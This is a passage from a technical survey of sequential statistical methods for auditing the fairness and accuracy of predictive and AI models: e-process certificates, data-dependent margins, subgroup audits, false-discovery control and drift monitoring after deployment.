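The limits are approximately $0.035-9.1/n$ for a certificate and $0.073+7.4/n$ for a violation. With these fixed bets, the audit may never reach a verdict on a model with a gap between 0.035 and 0.073. Bets that adapt to the data shrink this range towards the tolerance.

A violating model gets a certificate with probability at most 5%, and a compliant model is declared in violation with probability at most 5%. For a model on either side of the tolerance, only one of the two verdicts would be wrong, so the total probability of error is also at most 5%. A model with a gap of exactly 0.05 belongs to both nulls, so the probability that it receives either verdict is at most 10%.

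The auditor can also set different thresholds for the two decisions. If a false certificate is much more harmful than a false alarm, the auditor could require $C_t\ge100$ to certify compliance but only $V_t\ge10$ to declare a violation, which limits the probability of a false certificate to 1% and that of a false alarm to 10%. At a gap of 0.02, certifying then takes about 930 pairs instead of 600.

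### What happens when the budget runs out

As with Wald's test, limiting the number of pairs cannot increase either error rate, but it leaves more audits without a verdict. If only positive gaps count and the auditor uses a bet of 0.33, about 63% of models with a gap of 0.02 are certified within 600 pairs, and about 84% within 1,000.

An auditor who can commit to a schedule for looking at the data may do better with a conventional design. In Sokolova and Sokolov's simulation of a trial with 20 equally spaced looks, a boundary calibrated for that schedule detected the treatment effect in 86.1% of runs, compared with 72.3% for the e-process. Both used about 140 patients per arm on average. The e-process did better when the simulated investigators looked at the data continuously.

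This loss comes from protecting against looks at the data that the investigators never take, not from the e-process format. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* gives a short proof that every sequential test with error rate $\alpha$ is equivalent to some e-process reaching $1/\alpha$. For example, the e-process can equal 0 until the test rejects and $1/\alpha$ afterwards.

In return, a later audit can build on the evidence from an unfinished one. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) describes how an investigator can report evidence below the threshold and later continue by multiplying in new e-values. If $E_t^{+}$ is 8 when the money runs out and $E_t^{-}$ is far above 20, a later audit of the same model needs to multiply $E_t^{+}$ by only 2.5 to reach 20. With an ordinary test that has used up its error rate, the auditor would have to start again.

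To combine audits, the auditor should multiply the $E^{+}$ values together and the $E^{-}$ values together, then take the smaller product. Suppose the first audit ends with $E^{+}=8$ and $E^{-}=3$, and an independent second audit ends with $E^{+}=3$ and $E^{-}=8$. Each product is 24, which is enough for a certificate. Multiplying the two minimums would give only 9. Both audits must test the same model, because evidence about an earlier version may not apply to a retrained one.

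### Reporting the smallest margin the data support

All this assumes that someone has chosen a sensible tolerance. Koobs and Koning think that this is often unrealistic, and they want regulators to stop asking for a verdict at a fixed tolerance unless their decision really depends on one. Instead, an analyst would report the smallest tolerance at which the data support a certificate. They call it a *data-dependent margin*:

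$$\hat\varepsilon_t=\inf\{m:\ C_t(m)\ge 1/\alpha\},$$

where $C_t(m)$ is the evidence for compliance with a tolerance of $m$. This is an upper confidence limit for the size of the gap. The probability that the true $|\Delta|$ is below $\hat\varepsilon_t$ at every step is at least 95%, by the same argument that turns e-processes into confidence sequences.

In the health-cost example with bets of 0.33, the margin is roughly $|\bar D_n|+0.015+9.1/n$. If the average difference is 0.02, the auditor can report a gap below 0.065 (\$3,250) after 300 pairs, below 0.050 (\$2,500) after 600 and below 0.044 (\$2,200) after 1,000. The test with a fixed tolerance of 0.05 would give "no verdict" after 300 pairs and "certified" after both 600 and 1,000. Anyone who has the margin can recover these verdicts by comparing it with 0.05.

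Their main argument is that the result gives a bound on the harm from decisions based on it. If the harm from a decision never decreases as the gap grows, then with probability at least 95%, the actual harm is no greater than the harm calculated as if the gap were $\hat\varepsilon_t$. This is because the actual harm can be greater only if the true gap is at least $\hat\varepsilon_t$, which happens at most 5% of the time. The bound holds for any such decision, even one that the regulator chooses after seeing the data.

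For example, suppose that harm is proportional to the gap and to the number of patients a model ranks, and a regulator would accept 10,000 patients at a gap of 0.05. With a margin of 0.065, the regulator could allow about 7,700 patients instead of waiting for a certificate. A verdict at a fixed tolerance contains enough information only if harm jumps at that tolerance and is otherwise constant. Koobs and Koning believe such cases are rare, because otherwise people would not find it so hard to choose a tolerance.

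This reasoning is convincing for harm to patients, which does not suddenly begin at $2,500, but it is weaker for legal compliance. If a law imposes a duty when the gap exceeds 5%, the consequences for the company jump at that point, and a test at 5% checks whether the duty applies.

A further proposal also lets the analyst choose the error rate after seeing the data. After 300 pairs with an average of 0.02, the evidence at a tolerance of 0.05 is about 4.4. The analyst could then claim a gap below 0.065 at an error rate of 5%, or a gap below 0.05 at an error rate of $1/4.4$, or 23%. An ordinary confidence limit does not allow this choice. E-values do, but their guarantee holds only on average. If each false claim at error rate $\alpha$ incurs a penalty of $1/\alpha$ points, the expected penalty is at most 1 however the analyst chooses. This does not imply that at most 5% of the claims labelled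 "5%" are false.

### The dispute over margins chosen from the data

Ng (2003), in *Issues of simultaneous tests for noninferiority and superiority*, objected to testing many tolerances on the same data, while accepting that this does not raise the error rate. The hypotheses are nested, since a gap above 0.06 is also above 0.05, so a false claim at any tolerance requires a false claim at the largest tolerance the model violates. But claiming the smallest tolerance that passes is much like choosing the hypothesis after seeing the data, which Ng considered unsuitable for a study meant to confirm a result.

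If an auditor repeated the study with the same number of people, the new data would support the original margin only about half the time. If 600 pairs yielded a margin of 0.050, for example, a second set of 600 pairs would often yield 0.055 or 0.060.

Campbell and Gustafson (2018) make a related objection in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, using an example they call "pathological". An analyst sees a 90% confidence interval of −0.2 to 0.5, sets the tolerance at 0.51, and declares equivalence. Every study passes under this rule, whatever the true difference, so the rule does not limit how often equivalence is declared falsely. They conclude that the tolerance must be independent of the data. Fixing it in advance ensures this, but a tolerance taken afterwards from an established standard can also be independent.

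The US Food and Drug Administration accepted a claim for the inhaled insulin Afrezza although the company had not specified a margin, because the upper limit of 0.3% was below the standard 0.4% margin for insulins. The maker of the anticoagulant ximelagatran had specified a margin of two percentage points and met it, but the agency's advisers considered that margin too generous. Concerns about liver damage also contributed to the agency's refusal to approve the drug.

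Koobs and Koning reply to the critics that nobody needs to control the error of rejecting a hypothesis chosen from the data, as long as the margin exceeds the true gap with 95% probability. They regard this guarantee as no less formal than that of a fixed test, and more useful for making decisions.

They are right about the mathematics, because "the gap is below 0.065" is a statement about the model, and the procedure produces a false statement of this kind at most 5% of the time. Ng's replication problem does not contradict this, because two audits that report limits of 0.050 and 0.060 can both be correct. The disagreement with Campbell and Gustafson is also smaller than it looks. A data-dependent margin is the upper end of a confidence interval, which they recommend reporting when no tolerance is fixed in advance, saying only that this "lacks the formalism of equivalence testing".

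The critics' objection does apply once somebody treats the margin as a pass. Showing that the gap is below 0.065 does not show that a gap of 0.065 is acceptable, and a company could present any margin as proof of fairness. If a regulator set the tolerance at 0.07 because the company had achieved 0.065, the company would be certain to pass. Campbell and Gustafson suggest that an independent party should set the tolerance, since researchers have an incentive to choose one that suits their results. A company whose model is under audit has the same incentive.

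An audit can satisfy both sides by fixing a limit of 0.05 in advance and publishing the margin alongside the verdict. A regulator who later decides that the limit was too generous, as happened with ximelagatran, could then check the model against a stricter one without a new audit.

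## Adaptive audits that must hold for every subgroup

The tests so far compare two groups that the auditor chose in advance. A model that treats men and women alike, and old and young alike, may still make large errors for older women. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit that covers every subgroup above a minimum size. The auditor searches for a subgroup for which the model performs badly while collecting data, without listing the subgroups beforehand, and can change the search after every result. The paper's formulas are for AI systems whose answers are either right or wrong.

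### The model's null and the auditor's null

Let $V(S)$ be the system's average score in subgroup $S$, such as its share of correct answers, and let $q$ be the lowest acceptable value. The audit tests two null hypotheses:

- The *model's null* is that $V(S)\ge q$ for every subgroup that makes up at least a given share of the population, which is 5% in the experiments. Rejecting it means that some subgroup fails.
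- The *auditor's null* is that, from step $m$ at the latest, every subgroup the auditor samples has $V(S_t)<q$. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this particular audit.

The number $m$ is the auditor's *budget* for learning where the failures are. The auditor's null replaces the violation null used so far. Here the violation null would be that some subgroup fails, and the auditor would need evidence about every possible subgroup to reject it.

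At each step the auditor uses the earlier results to choose a subgroup $S_t$, draws a case from it at random, and scores the answer. The evidence against the model's null is a likelihood ratio like the one in Wald's test:

$$E_t^{\text{mod}}=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{p(Y_k;\gamma_k)}{p(Y_k;q)},\qquad \gamma_k<q,$$

where $p(Y;\gamma)$ is the probability of score $Y$ if the accuracy is $\gamma$. With $q=0.85$ and $\gamma_k=0.65$, a wrong answer multiplies the evidence by 2.33 and a right answer multiplies it by 0.76. If every subgroup complies, the expected factor is at most 1 whichever subgroup the auditor chooses, so the product is an e-process. The auditor declares a violation when it reaches 20.

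The auditor can fix $\gamma_k$ or estimate it from earlier cases. Zhou and colleagues also offer a version that divides the initial wealth among many possible starting times, so losses during the early search affect only part of it.

The evidence against the auditor's null has the same form but starts at step $m$ and uses values above $q$:

$$E_t^{\text{aud}}=\prod_{k=m}^{t}\frac{p(Y_k;\gamma_k')}{p(Y_k;q)},\qquad \gamma_k'>q.$$

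Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully start before step $m$. Until then, a search that is about to find a failing subgroup can be indistinguishable from one that never will. A test that often passed the system this early when the search would never find a failing subgroup would therefore pass it equally often when the search was about to find one, and those passes would be errors.

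Passing also requires more cases after step $m$. With $q=0.85$, a right answer multiplies the evidence by at most $1/0.85$, so the system needs at least 19 right answers to pass. With a budget of 40, it cannot pass before the 58th case.

The two nulls cannot both be true, because if every subgroup complies, the auditor cannot be sampling a failing one. The auditor can therefore test each null at 5% and keep the total error rate at 5%.

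### When passing means that every subgroup complies

Both nulls can be false, though, when a failing subgroup exists but the auditor does not settle on it. The system may then pass, and the 5% guarantee does not cover this outcome.

A theorem gives conditions under which this problem disappears. Zhou and colleagues call a search strategy *asymptotically consistent* if, whenever a failing subgroup exists, the performance of the chosen subgroups converges to a value below $q$. If a failing subgroup exists, an auditor using such a strategy eventually samples only failing subgroups, so the auditor's null is true for a large enough budget. Conversely, if the auditor's null is true, the subgroups that the auditor ends up sampling fail, so the model's null is false. As the budget grows without limit, each null therefore becomes the negation of the other, and passing the audit means that every subgroup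 complies.

The theorem does not specify how large the budget must be. Suppose a failing subgroup contains 5% of patients and the auditor starts by sampling at random. Forty draws include two of these patients on average, and none 13% of the time.

The definition of consistency is also strict enough to exclude an auditor who never stops exploring compliant subgroups, even if only occasionally. Such exploration makes the auditor's null false even after the auditor has found a real failure. One remedy is to leave $E_t^{\text{aud}}$ unchanged at exploratory steps and test for failure only in the subgroups the auditor currently suspects.

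### What the experiments found

The main experiment used GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Zhou and colleagues simulated whether an AI system answered each one correctly. The accuracy threshold was 85%, and the three flawed systems had chemistry accuracies of 25–40%, 50–75% and 60–77%. They ran 100 audits per setting, each with a budget of 40 and a maximum of 250 cases.

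An "oracle" auditor that knew where the failures were could detect them with only 15 to 25 cases. So the claim that an audit can reach a conclusion with as few as 20 observations applies to finding a violation when the auditor already has a very good idea of where to look. The realistic auditor trained small neural networks on the text of the questions to predict where the system would fail. With this auditor, the most powerful test both estimated $\gamma_k$ and spread its wealth over starting times.

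No method reported a failure in the system that had none. The better auditors needed more cases to pass this system, because they kept finding its weaker areas. Budgets of 10 and 70 gave similar results.

The simulation is not a hard test of searching for rare subgroups, because chemistry makes up 42% of the questions. The worst of the three systems could not have exceeded 75% overall accuracy even with perfect answers in the other subjects, so a plain random sample would also have revealed a failure.

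A second experiment audited a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators in 88% of 2,268 comparisons, but agreement varied from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The overall rate was therefore above the 83% threshold, even though 11 categories fell below it. The auditor learned to sample the weak categories more often, and the same version of the test again had the highest power, although failing categories were still common in this experiment.

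### Replacing right-or-wrong scores with regression losses

For a regression model, the natural requirement is bounded group loss, with the same ceiling $\zeta$ for every subgroup above the minimum size. With losses $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, betting payoffs can replace the likelihood ratios:

$$1+\lambda_t(\ell_t-\zeta),\quad 0\le\lambda_t\le\frac1\zeta,\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1+\lambda_t(\zeta-\ell_t),\quad 0\le\lambda_t\le\frac{1}{1-\zeta}.$$

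To look for a violation, the auditor multiplies the left-hand payoffs from the start. To pass the model, the auditor multiplies the right-hand payoffs from step $m$. If every loss is 0 or 1, suitable bets make the payoffs equal to the likelihood ratios. For losses between 0 and 1, the payoffs are at least as large as the values the same likelihood formula would give.

As in the betting test, looking for a violation doesn't require a cap on health costs, but passing the model does, because a very large loss would make the right-hand payoff negative.

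In this example, the ceiling is 0.10 and losses have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the auditor's suspects have an average loss of 0.15, a test with a bet of 4 detects the violation after roughly 25 cases. If their average loss is 0.05, passing takes roughly 60 cases after the budget, and it would take 29 cases even if every loss were zero.

The auditor must draw people at random from the chosen subgroup rather than pick the hardest cases. Suppose 2% of patients have a loss of 0.20 and the rest have a loss of 0.02. The worst subgroup containing 5% of patients has an average loss of 0.092, so the model complies with a ceiling of 0.10. An auditor who samples only the worst 2% would wrongly report a violation. The appendix to Zhou and colleagues' paper describes an auditor who runs this risk by picking the single question with the lowest predicted accuracy.

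For an audit of every subgroup, the mean signed error is a better choice than the gap in mean prediction. People with high predicted costs are themselves a subgroup, so any useful model would fail a test of the gap. If predictions are normal with a standard deviation of 0.21, the top 5% average 0.43 above the overall mean. The mean signed error can be close to zero even for this group. If the audit sets a ceiling on the loss, the ceiling must be high enough to pass subgroups of patients whose costs no model can predict well.

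### Many groups named in advance

If a regulator names the groups, the auditor does not need to search and can test the ordinary violation null for each one. Whether the threshold needs a correction depends on the claim. For $K$ groups and a 5% error rate, the requirements are:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| All $K$ groups comply | 20 for compliance in every group |
| At least one group violates | an average of 20 for violation across groups |
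| A named group violates | $20K$ for violation in that group |
| A named group complies, whatever the others do | $20K$ for compliance in that group |

Testing ten compliant groups for violations gives ten chances of a false alarm, so the e-value threshold for naming a group rises from 20 to 200. A certificate covering all ten groups needs no correction, for the same reason that Koobs and Koning can take the minimum of two e-values. An auditor who wants to certify seven groups and leave three undecided does need the correction, because each certificate is then a separate claim.

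However, a joint certificate is harder to get. The betting test needed at most 1,000 pairs to certify about 84% of models with a gap of 0.02. If ten groups each have that gap and their results are independent, all ten pass within 1,000 pairs per group only about 17% of the time.

Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018), in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, show that some of this sampling is unavoidable. They study tests that stop when one group is clearly on the wrong side of a threshold or all groups are clearly on the right side. For normal differences and a 5% error rate, their bound implies that finding a gap of 0.10 takes at least 190 pairs on average, nearly all from the violating group. Certifying ten groups with gaps of 0.02 takes an average of at least 530 pairs per group, or 5,300 in total.

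The best way to divide samples among the groups depends on whether any group violates the tolerance, which the auditor does not yet know. Murphy Sampling draws plausible values for the group means, assuming that at least one group does, and then samples the group with the worst drawn value. Sampling concentrates on a violating group if one exists, and otherwise on the groups nearest the threshold, as a certificate requires.

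### The betting test with several groups

Chugg and colleagues extend their test of exact equality to $J+1$ groups by playing $J$ games, each between neighbouring groups in a list. These comparisons are enough because if all neighbours are equal, all groups are equal. The auditor rejects equality when the wealth in any game reaches $J/\alpha$.

This shortcut can require a lot more data. Suppose six groups have mean predictions that rise in steps of 0.02. The first and last groups differ by 0.10, but each game compares groups that differ by only 0.02, so it needs about 25 times as many pairs as a direct comparison of the first and last.

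Testing only neighbouring groups is not enough when the audit allows a tolerance. If four groups have means that rise in steps of 0.04, every neighbouring pair is within a tolerance of 0.05, but the first and last groups differ by 0.12. The auditor therefore has to test every pair in both directions. For five groups, this takes 20 games, each with a wealth threshold of 400, compared with four games and a threshold of 80 for exact equality. The auditor can instead reject when the average wealth across the games reaches 20, but this does not identify which pair exceeds the tolerance.

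### Controlling the share of false flags

An auditor who screens many groups may accept a few false flags as long as most flags are right. The *false discovery rate*, or false flagging rate, is the expected share of flagged groups that comply, counted as zero if there are no flags. When all groups comply, it equals the probability of raising at least one flag.

For sequential audits, the e-BH procedure controls this rate. Lin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection*, combine it with a rule for choosing which group to sample next. The auditor sorts the $K$ e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest $k$ for which

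$$E_{(k)}\ge\frac{K}{\alpha k},$$

and flags the top $k$ groups. Suppose ten groups are under audit, $\alpha$ is 10%, and the four largest e-values are 60, 40, 35 and 30. The fourth exceeds $10/(0.1\times4)=25$, so the auditor flags all four, provided the other six are small. A threshold of 100 for each group would flag none. If the auditor samples only groups without a flag, later data never cancel an earlier one.

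The guarantee holds at any stopping time and for overlapping groups, but *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) requires each e-process to be valid given the data from all groups, not just its own. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (2025) makes the same distinction. This condition matters if ten groups share one reference person at each step. An auditor who looks at the first group's difference before betting on the second already knows something about that person's prediction. Placing all ten bets before looking at any of the differences avoids the problem.

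For fixed samples, Tang and colleagues combine their constrained empirical likelihood test with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the version of this rule for p-values. They prove that the combination controls the false flagging rate in large samples if the groups do not overlap and the reference value is known. In simulations with 26 groups of about 38 people, all exactly at the tolerance, it raised a false flag in 5 of 100 audits. Their adjusted early-warning test did so in 85 or 90, depending on the distribution, which makes it unsuitable for this purpose. Controlling false flags in such small groups leaves the constrained test with low power. It flagged 29% of the groups when every group exceeded the tolerance by a quarter of a standard deviation.

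### The bootstrap audit

In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) limit the probability of issuing any false certificate. For flags, they limit only the false discovery rate, because they consider a false flag less harmful.

To certify groups, the auditor repeatedly resamples the audit data with replacement. In each resample, the auditor measures how far every group's disparity moves from its original estimate, scales these deviations by group size and records the largest. The 95th percentile of the recorded values gives margins that hold for all groups at once. Overlapping groups tend to deviate together, so these margins are smaller than those from a correction based only on the number of groups. The method also covers infinitely many groups, such as all age ranges. In the recommended version, the margin shrinks with the square root of the group's size,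 but below a chosen minimum share it grows much faster as groups get smaller.

Cherian and Candès tested this on a linear regression model whose errors grow with its input. They certified intervals of the input on which the mean squared error was below 0.5, allowing a 10% chance of any false certificate. Over 200 trials, the observed false-certificate rate was 10.5% with 100 observations and 6.5% with 1,600. The share of compliant intervals that were certified rose from 15% to 71%. In a harder case with every interval at the limit, the false-certificate rate was 17% with 400 observations and 9.5% with 1,600. The guarantee holds only for large samples and does not allow repeated looks at the data.

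The proof for flags covers cases with a known target and either non-overlapping groups or right-or-wrong scores, so it does not cover a regression model's squared errors in overlapping groups. In an experiment of that kind, with a linear model predicting income, the false discovery rate stayed well below the 10% limit. An auditor who wants a proof that the limit holds can use e-BH.

Both methods have been tried on COMPAS, a score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Among defendants labelled high-risk, Cherian and Candès found with 90% confidence that Black defendants were at least 1.87 percentage points more likely to reoffend than white defendants. Tang and colleagues report a bound of 2.51 points and call it stronger, but they estimate the white defendants' rate from the same data and then treat it as known, which overstates the precision. They also use 2,174 records instead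 of 2,525.

### How a weak search weakens the certificate

In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, two weaker auditors often passed flawed systems. One sampled evenly across known categories, and the other learned where to look from 30 cases and then stopped learning. Those passes were correct rejections of the auditor's null hypothesis, but a reader could easily take them as proof that the system works for everyone, a claim Zhou and colleagues warn against making when the auditor is weak.

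A strong search for unfairly treated subgroups may be impossible in practice. Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024) point out in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* that finding such subgroups, when they are defined by combinations of characteristics, is as hard as agnostic learning, which means finding the best rule of a given type when no rule fits perfectly. No efficient general algorithm was known at the time. Efficient methods do exist for some simple types of subgroup if the data follow a convenient distribution, such as the normal.

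Data are also scarce. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 59,048 subgroups if each can be yes, no or ignored. With a correction for testing that many subgroups, identifying one that violates the tolerance takes less than five times as much data from that subgroup as a single test would. But many of these subgroups contain almost nobody, and *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* notes that confidence intervals for such groups are often too wide to support any conclusion.

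An auditor can at least plant failures to measure how well a search finds them, as Zhou and colleagues did in their simulation. For the health-cost model, the auditor could add an error to the predictions for randomly chosen small subgroups and record how often the search finds those subgroups within the budget. If the search finds only 30% of planted failures that affect 5% of patients, a pass is weak evidence that no real failure of that size exists.

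## Monitoring the disparity after the model is deployed

A certificate covers one model and one population. If older people join group 1 after the audit, the gap in mean prediction can rise above 0.05 without any change to the model. The error gap can widen even if the same people stay, for example when a new drug makes one group's care more expensive. The auditor has to keep collecting data to notice such changes.

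### The risk tracker

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a sequential test for this purpose. They compare a model's expected loss, or *risk*, in two settings. $R_S$ is the risk on the source, the population that supplied the test data before launch. $R_T$ is the risk on the target, the people the model meets in use. The null hypothesis is

$$R_T\le R_S+\varepsilon_{\text{tol}},$$

so a change in the population matters only if it makes the model worse by more than the tolerance. A test for any change at all would also raise alarms about harmless ones.

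The auditor knows neither risk and works with two bounds. The source sample has a fixed size, so an ordinary upper bound $\hat U_S$ is enough there. On the target, the auditor recomputes a lower bound $\hat L_t$ from a confidence sequence after each new outcome, and raises an alarm when

$$\hat L_t>\hat U_S+\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}.$$

If both bounds hold, the alarm is correct, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the bounds' failure probabilities. Podkopaev and Ramdas usually give each bound half of the total.

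The target population may also keep changing. In that case the tracker uses the *running risk*, the average of the expected losses up to now:

$$R_T^{(t)}=\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mathbb E\big[\ell(f(X_i),Y_i)\big].$$

The null hypothesis is then that the running risk never exceeds $R_S+\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$. The outcomes must be independent, but the auditor assumes nothing about how their distribution changes. The betting intervals of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas require a constant mean, so for drifting data Podkopaev and Ramdas use a variance-adaptive bound by Howard and colleagues that covers the running average.

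All the experiments concern classifiers. One simulation used a tolerance of 0.05, varied the share of one class in the target data, and tested up to 2,000 cases, with 250 repetitions. Variance-adaptive bounds detected harmful changes more often and sooner than Hoeffding's inequality did. In a second simulation, the class share rose from 25% to 85% in steps of ten percentage points, one every 200 cases, and the tracker consistently detected the rise in running risk.

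The size of the source sample limits how small a rise in the error rate the tracker can detect. With 1,000 source cases, the upper bound in these simulations was about 0.025 above the estimate. The error rate after deployment therefore has to rise by about 0.075, rather than 0.05, before the tracker will usually raise an alarm, even with unlimited target data.

On real images, it was hard to judge by eye how a change would affect the model. Shifted images consistently triggered alarms for a network that classifies handwritten digits, although a person would probably find them the easiest of the distorted images to read. For a classifier of small photographs, only the heaviest of three levels of artificial fog was consistently harmful.

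### Tracking a gap in regression error

The tracker follows a single average loss, but an auditor can replace the loss with a difference between groups. In the health-cost example, let

$$G_t=\big(f(X_t^1)-Y_t^1\big)-\big(f(X_t^0)-Y_t^0\big)$$

be the difference between the signed errors of the two people in a pair. With costs capped at $50,000, $G_t$ lies between −2 and 2, so $(G_t+2)/4$ lies between 0 and 1 and can take the place of the loss.

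The auditor then has to choose between a fixed threshold and a comparison with the gap at launch, both of which Podkopaev and Ramdas allow. A comparison with launch suits a general quality check but is a poor choice for compliance, because a model that starts with a gap of 0.04 could reach 0.09 without violating a null that permits an increase of 0.05. With a fixed threshold of 0.05, the auditor needs no source sample and raises an alarm when the lower bound on the running gap exceeds 0.05.

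Suppose $G_t$ has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the error gap is 0.10 throughout. With the explicit variance-adaptive formula of Howard and colleagues, the alarm comes after about 2,500 pairs, compared with 1,700 for a gap in mean prediction of the same size. More pairs are needed because $G_t$ has a wider range. Because outcomes take a year to arrive, an alarm is also based on last year's patients.

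### What drift does to the other tests

For the tests in earlier sections, the meaning of a verdict under drift depends on how the auditor bets. Take a fixed bet $\lambda$ against the compliance null, and let $\Delta_i$ be the gap at step $i$ and $\bar\Delta_t$ the average gap up to step $t$. A product of positive numbers is never larger than it would be if each equalled their average, so the expected payoffs satisfy

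$$\prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1+\lambda(\Delta_i-\varepsilon)\big)\le\big(1+\lambda(\bar\Delta_t-\varepsilon)\big)^t .$$

The right-hand side is at most 1 whenever the average gap $\bar\Delta_t$ is within the tolerance. The wealth divided by the left-hand product is an e-process, so the probability that the wealth reaches 20 while the average gap is within the tolerance is at most 5%. The same argument works for certificates.

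| Procedure | What its verdict concerns under drift |
|---|---|
| Wald's test, normal differences with known spread, thresholds that satisfy Ville's inequality | the average gap so far |
| VeriFair's intervals and the explicit formula of Howard and colleagues | the average gap so far |
| Fixed bets, or wealth divided among fixed bets | the average gap so far |
| Bets that adapt to the data | the gap at one step or more |
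| Betting intervals of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas | no guarantee unless the gap is constant |

With adaptive, nonnegative bets, an alarm means that the gap exceeded 0.05 at some step, even if the average never did. A certificate from adaptive bets means only that the gap was below 0.05 at some step, so an auditor who expects drift should certify with fixed bets.

Chugg and colleagues prove a drift result for their test of exact equality, which they leave unchanged. The model may change as well as the population. The null is that the gap is zero at every step, and the alternative is that from some step on it is never zero again. If the gap stays above $\Delta_{\inf}>0$ from step $n$ on, the expected stopping time is at most of the order

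$$n+\frac{1}{\Delta_{\inf}^2}\log\frac{1}{\Delta_{\inf}^2\,\alpha}.$$

The bound ignores constant factors, including one on $n$, so it allows the delay after the gap opens to grow with $n$, the length of the fair period. The delay can grow because Online Newton Step, the rule that sets the bets, adjusts them more slowly as data accumulate. By a rough calculation, after 10,000 pairs without a gap, the test needs about 800 more to detect a gap of 0.10, while a new test with a fixed bet of 0.5 would need about 80.

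In an experiment on census data, Chugg and colleagues switched from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 steps. The betting test kept its false-alarm rate within the limit and, at a given false-alarm rate, detected the violation sooner than the corrected permutation tests. The permutation tests lost their guarantee because reshuffling group labels is valid only if the data's distribution stays the same.

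A gap that opens and later closes fits neither hypothesis. Chugg and colleagues accept this, because a test could catch every short-lived gap only if its wealth grew impossibly fast. They expect the test to reject if the gap lasts long enough. With a tolerance of 0.05 and a fixed bet of 0.5, a gap of 0.10 that lasts for 100 pairs multiplies the wealth by only about four, so the test will often miss it.

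### How a running average hides a recent rise

Lasting violations can also go unnoticed for a long time if the auditor tracks the average gap. Suppose the gap is 0.02 for the first 10,000 pairs and then jumps to 0.10. The average passes 0.05 only after another 6,000 pairs. If the first 10,000 pairs took a year to collect, the next 6,000 would take more than seven months at the same rate. With the formula of Howard and colleagues, the lower bound passes 0.05 only about 10,000 pairs after the jump.

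Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Fairness* that an average of values between 0 and 1 can move by at most $1/t$ at step $t$, so it reacts more slowly the longer the system has been running. They therefore distinguish a system's average fairness from its current fairness. A slow average can also raise an alarm after the owner has already fixed the problem.

Podkopaev and Ramdas mention a remedy from changepoint detection: start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any of them rejects. With a fixed bet this is easy, because the largest wealth among all these tests follows the rule

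$$M_t=\max(M_{t-1},1)\,\big(1+\lambda(D_t-\varepsilon)\big).$$

With so many tests, however, a false alarm will usually come eventually, so the auditor instead controls the average time until the first one. By a result of Lorden, this average is at least $1/\alpha$ pairs if each test has error rate $\alpha$. At an error rate of 5%, the guaranteed average is only 20 pairs, which is too short to be useful. To guarantee an average of at least 10,000 pairs, the auditor has to raise the wealth threshold from 20 to 10,000. With a bet of 0.5, the auditor then detects the jump to 0.10 about 670 pairs after it happens, however long the model complied before.

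Another approach, presented in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023), directly estimates the current gap in quantities such as mean credit score between two groups of borrowers. The monitor needs a *change function*, which gives the effect of each event on a group's mean. If a repaid loan raises one person's score by a point, it raises the average of a group of $N$ people by $1/N$. Because the auditor knows every later change, they can update old observations instead of averaging over outdated ones. Such a function seems hard to obtain for health costs, since nobody knows how much one hospital visit changes a group's expected spending.

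### Intervals for one date and intervals for every date

In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) build monitors that read a system's decisions one at a time and report an interval for its disparity after each. They model the system as a Markov chain, in which the next event depends on the current state, so successive events need not be independent. "Static" means that the chain's rules do not change, which excludes the drift discussed above. One of their examples is the gap in mean salary between two groups of new recruits, which has the same form as a gap in mean prediction.

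A monitor is either *pointwise sound*, reporting an ordinary confidence interval at each step, or *uniformly sound*, reporting a confidence sequence. Pointwise intervals are enough for an auditor who reads the result once, on a date fixed in advance, such as the deadline for an annual report. An auditor who acts as soon as an interval clears the tolerance needs a uniformly sound monitor.

When the monitor has access to the state of the chain, it combines events into one stream of independent values, much as an auditor pairs people from two groups. Hoeffding's inequality then gives the pointwise interval, and a bound by Howard and colleagues gives the uniform one. For values with the range of $D_t$, the 95% interval narrows to ±0.03 after 8,200 pairs with the pointwise formula and after about 43,000 with the published uniform formula, which gives a wider interval than necessary. Applying the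 bound of Howard and colleagues directly reduces the uniform figure to about 21,000, so the stronger guarantee requires 2.6 times as many pairs as the pointwise one. This ratio grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the sample size.

Uniform monitoring widens the interval more when part of the state is hidden, as it is whenever a bank's records omit something that affects its decisions. The uniform monitor then divides its error probability among all the steps, and after a million events its interval is 2.9 times as wide as the pointwise one.

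Dependence between events can widen the interval far more than requiring it to hold at all times does. With hidden states, the width also depends on the chain's mixing time, roughly the number of steps until its starting state has little effect. In a lending simulation with 171 hidden states, the only available upper limit on the mixing time was about 170,000. Even with pointwise intervals, reducing the error margin for the difference in approval rates from 1 to 0.1 would have taken about $10^{12}$ observations. After 700 million, the interval still covered every possible value from −1 to 1. If the auditor can draw people independently, the interval doesn't need to account for mixing time.

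### Monitoring with few outcomes or none

Outcomes can be late or expensive to collect. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces them with a second model that predicts the first model's error from a person's features. These predictions are usually poor, so the method uses them only to separate large errors from small ones. Using labelled data from before launch, it looks for a threshold on the true error and another on the predicted error. It flags cases whose predicted error is above its threshold, and the thresholds must be set so that at most 20% of flagged cases have a true error below the other. After launch, it tracks the share of cases that are flagged.

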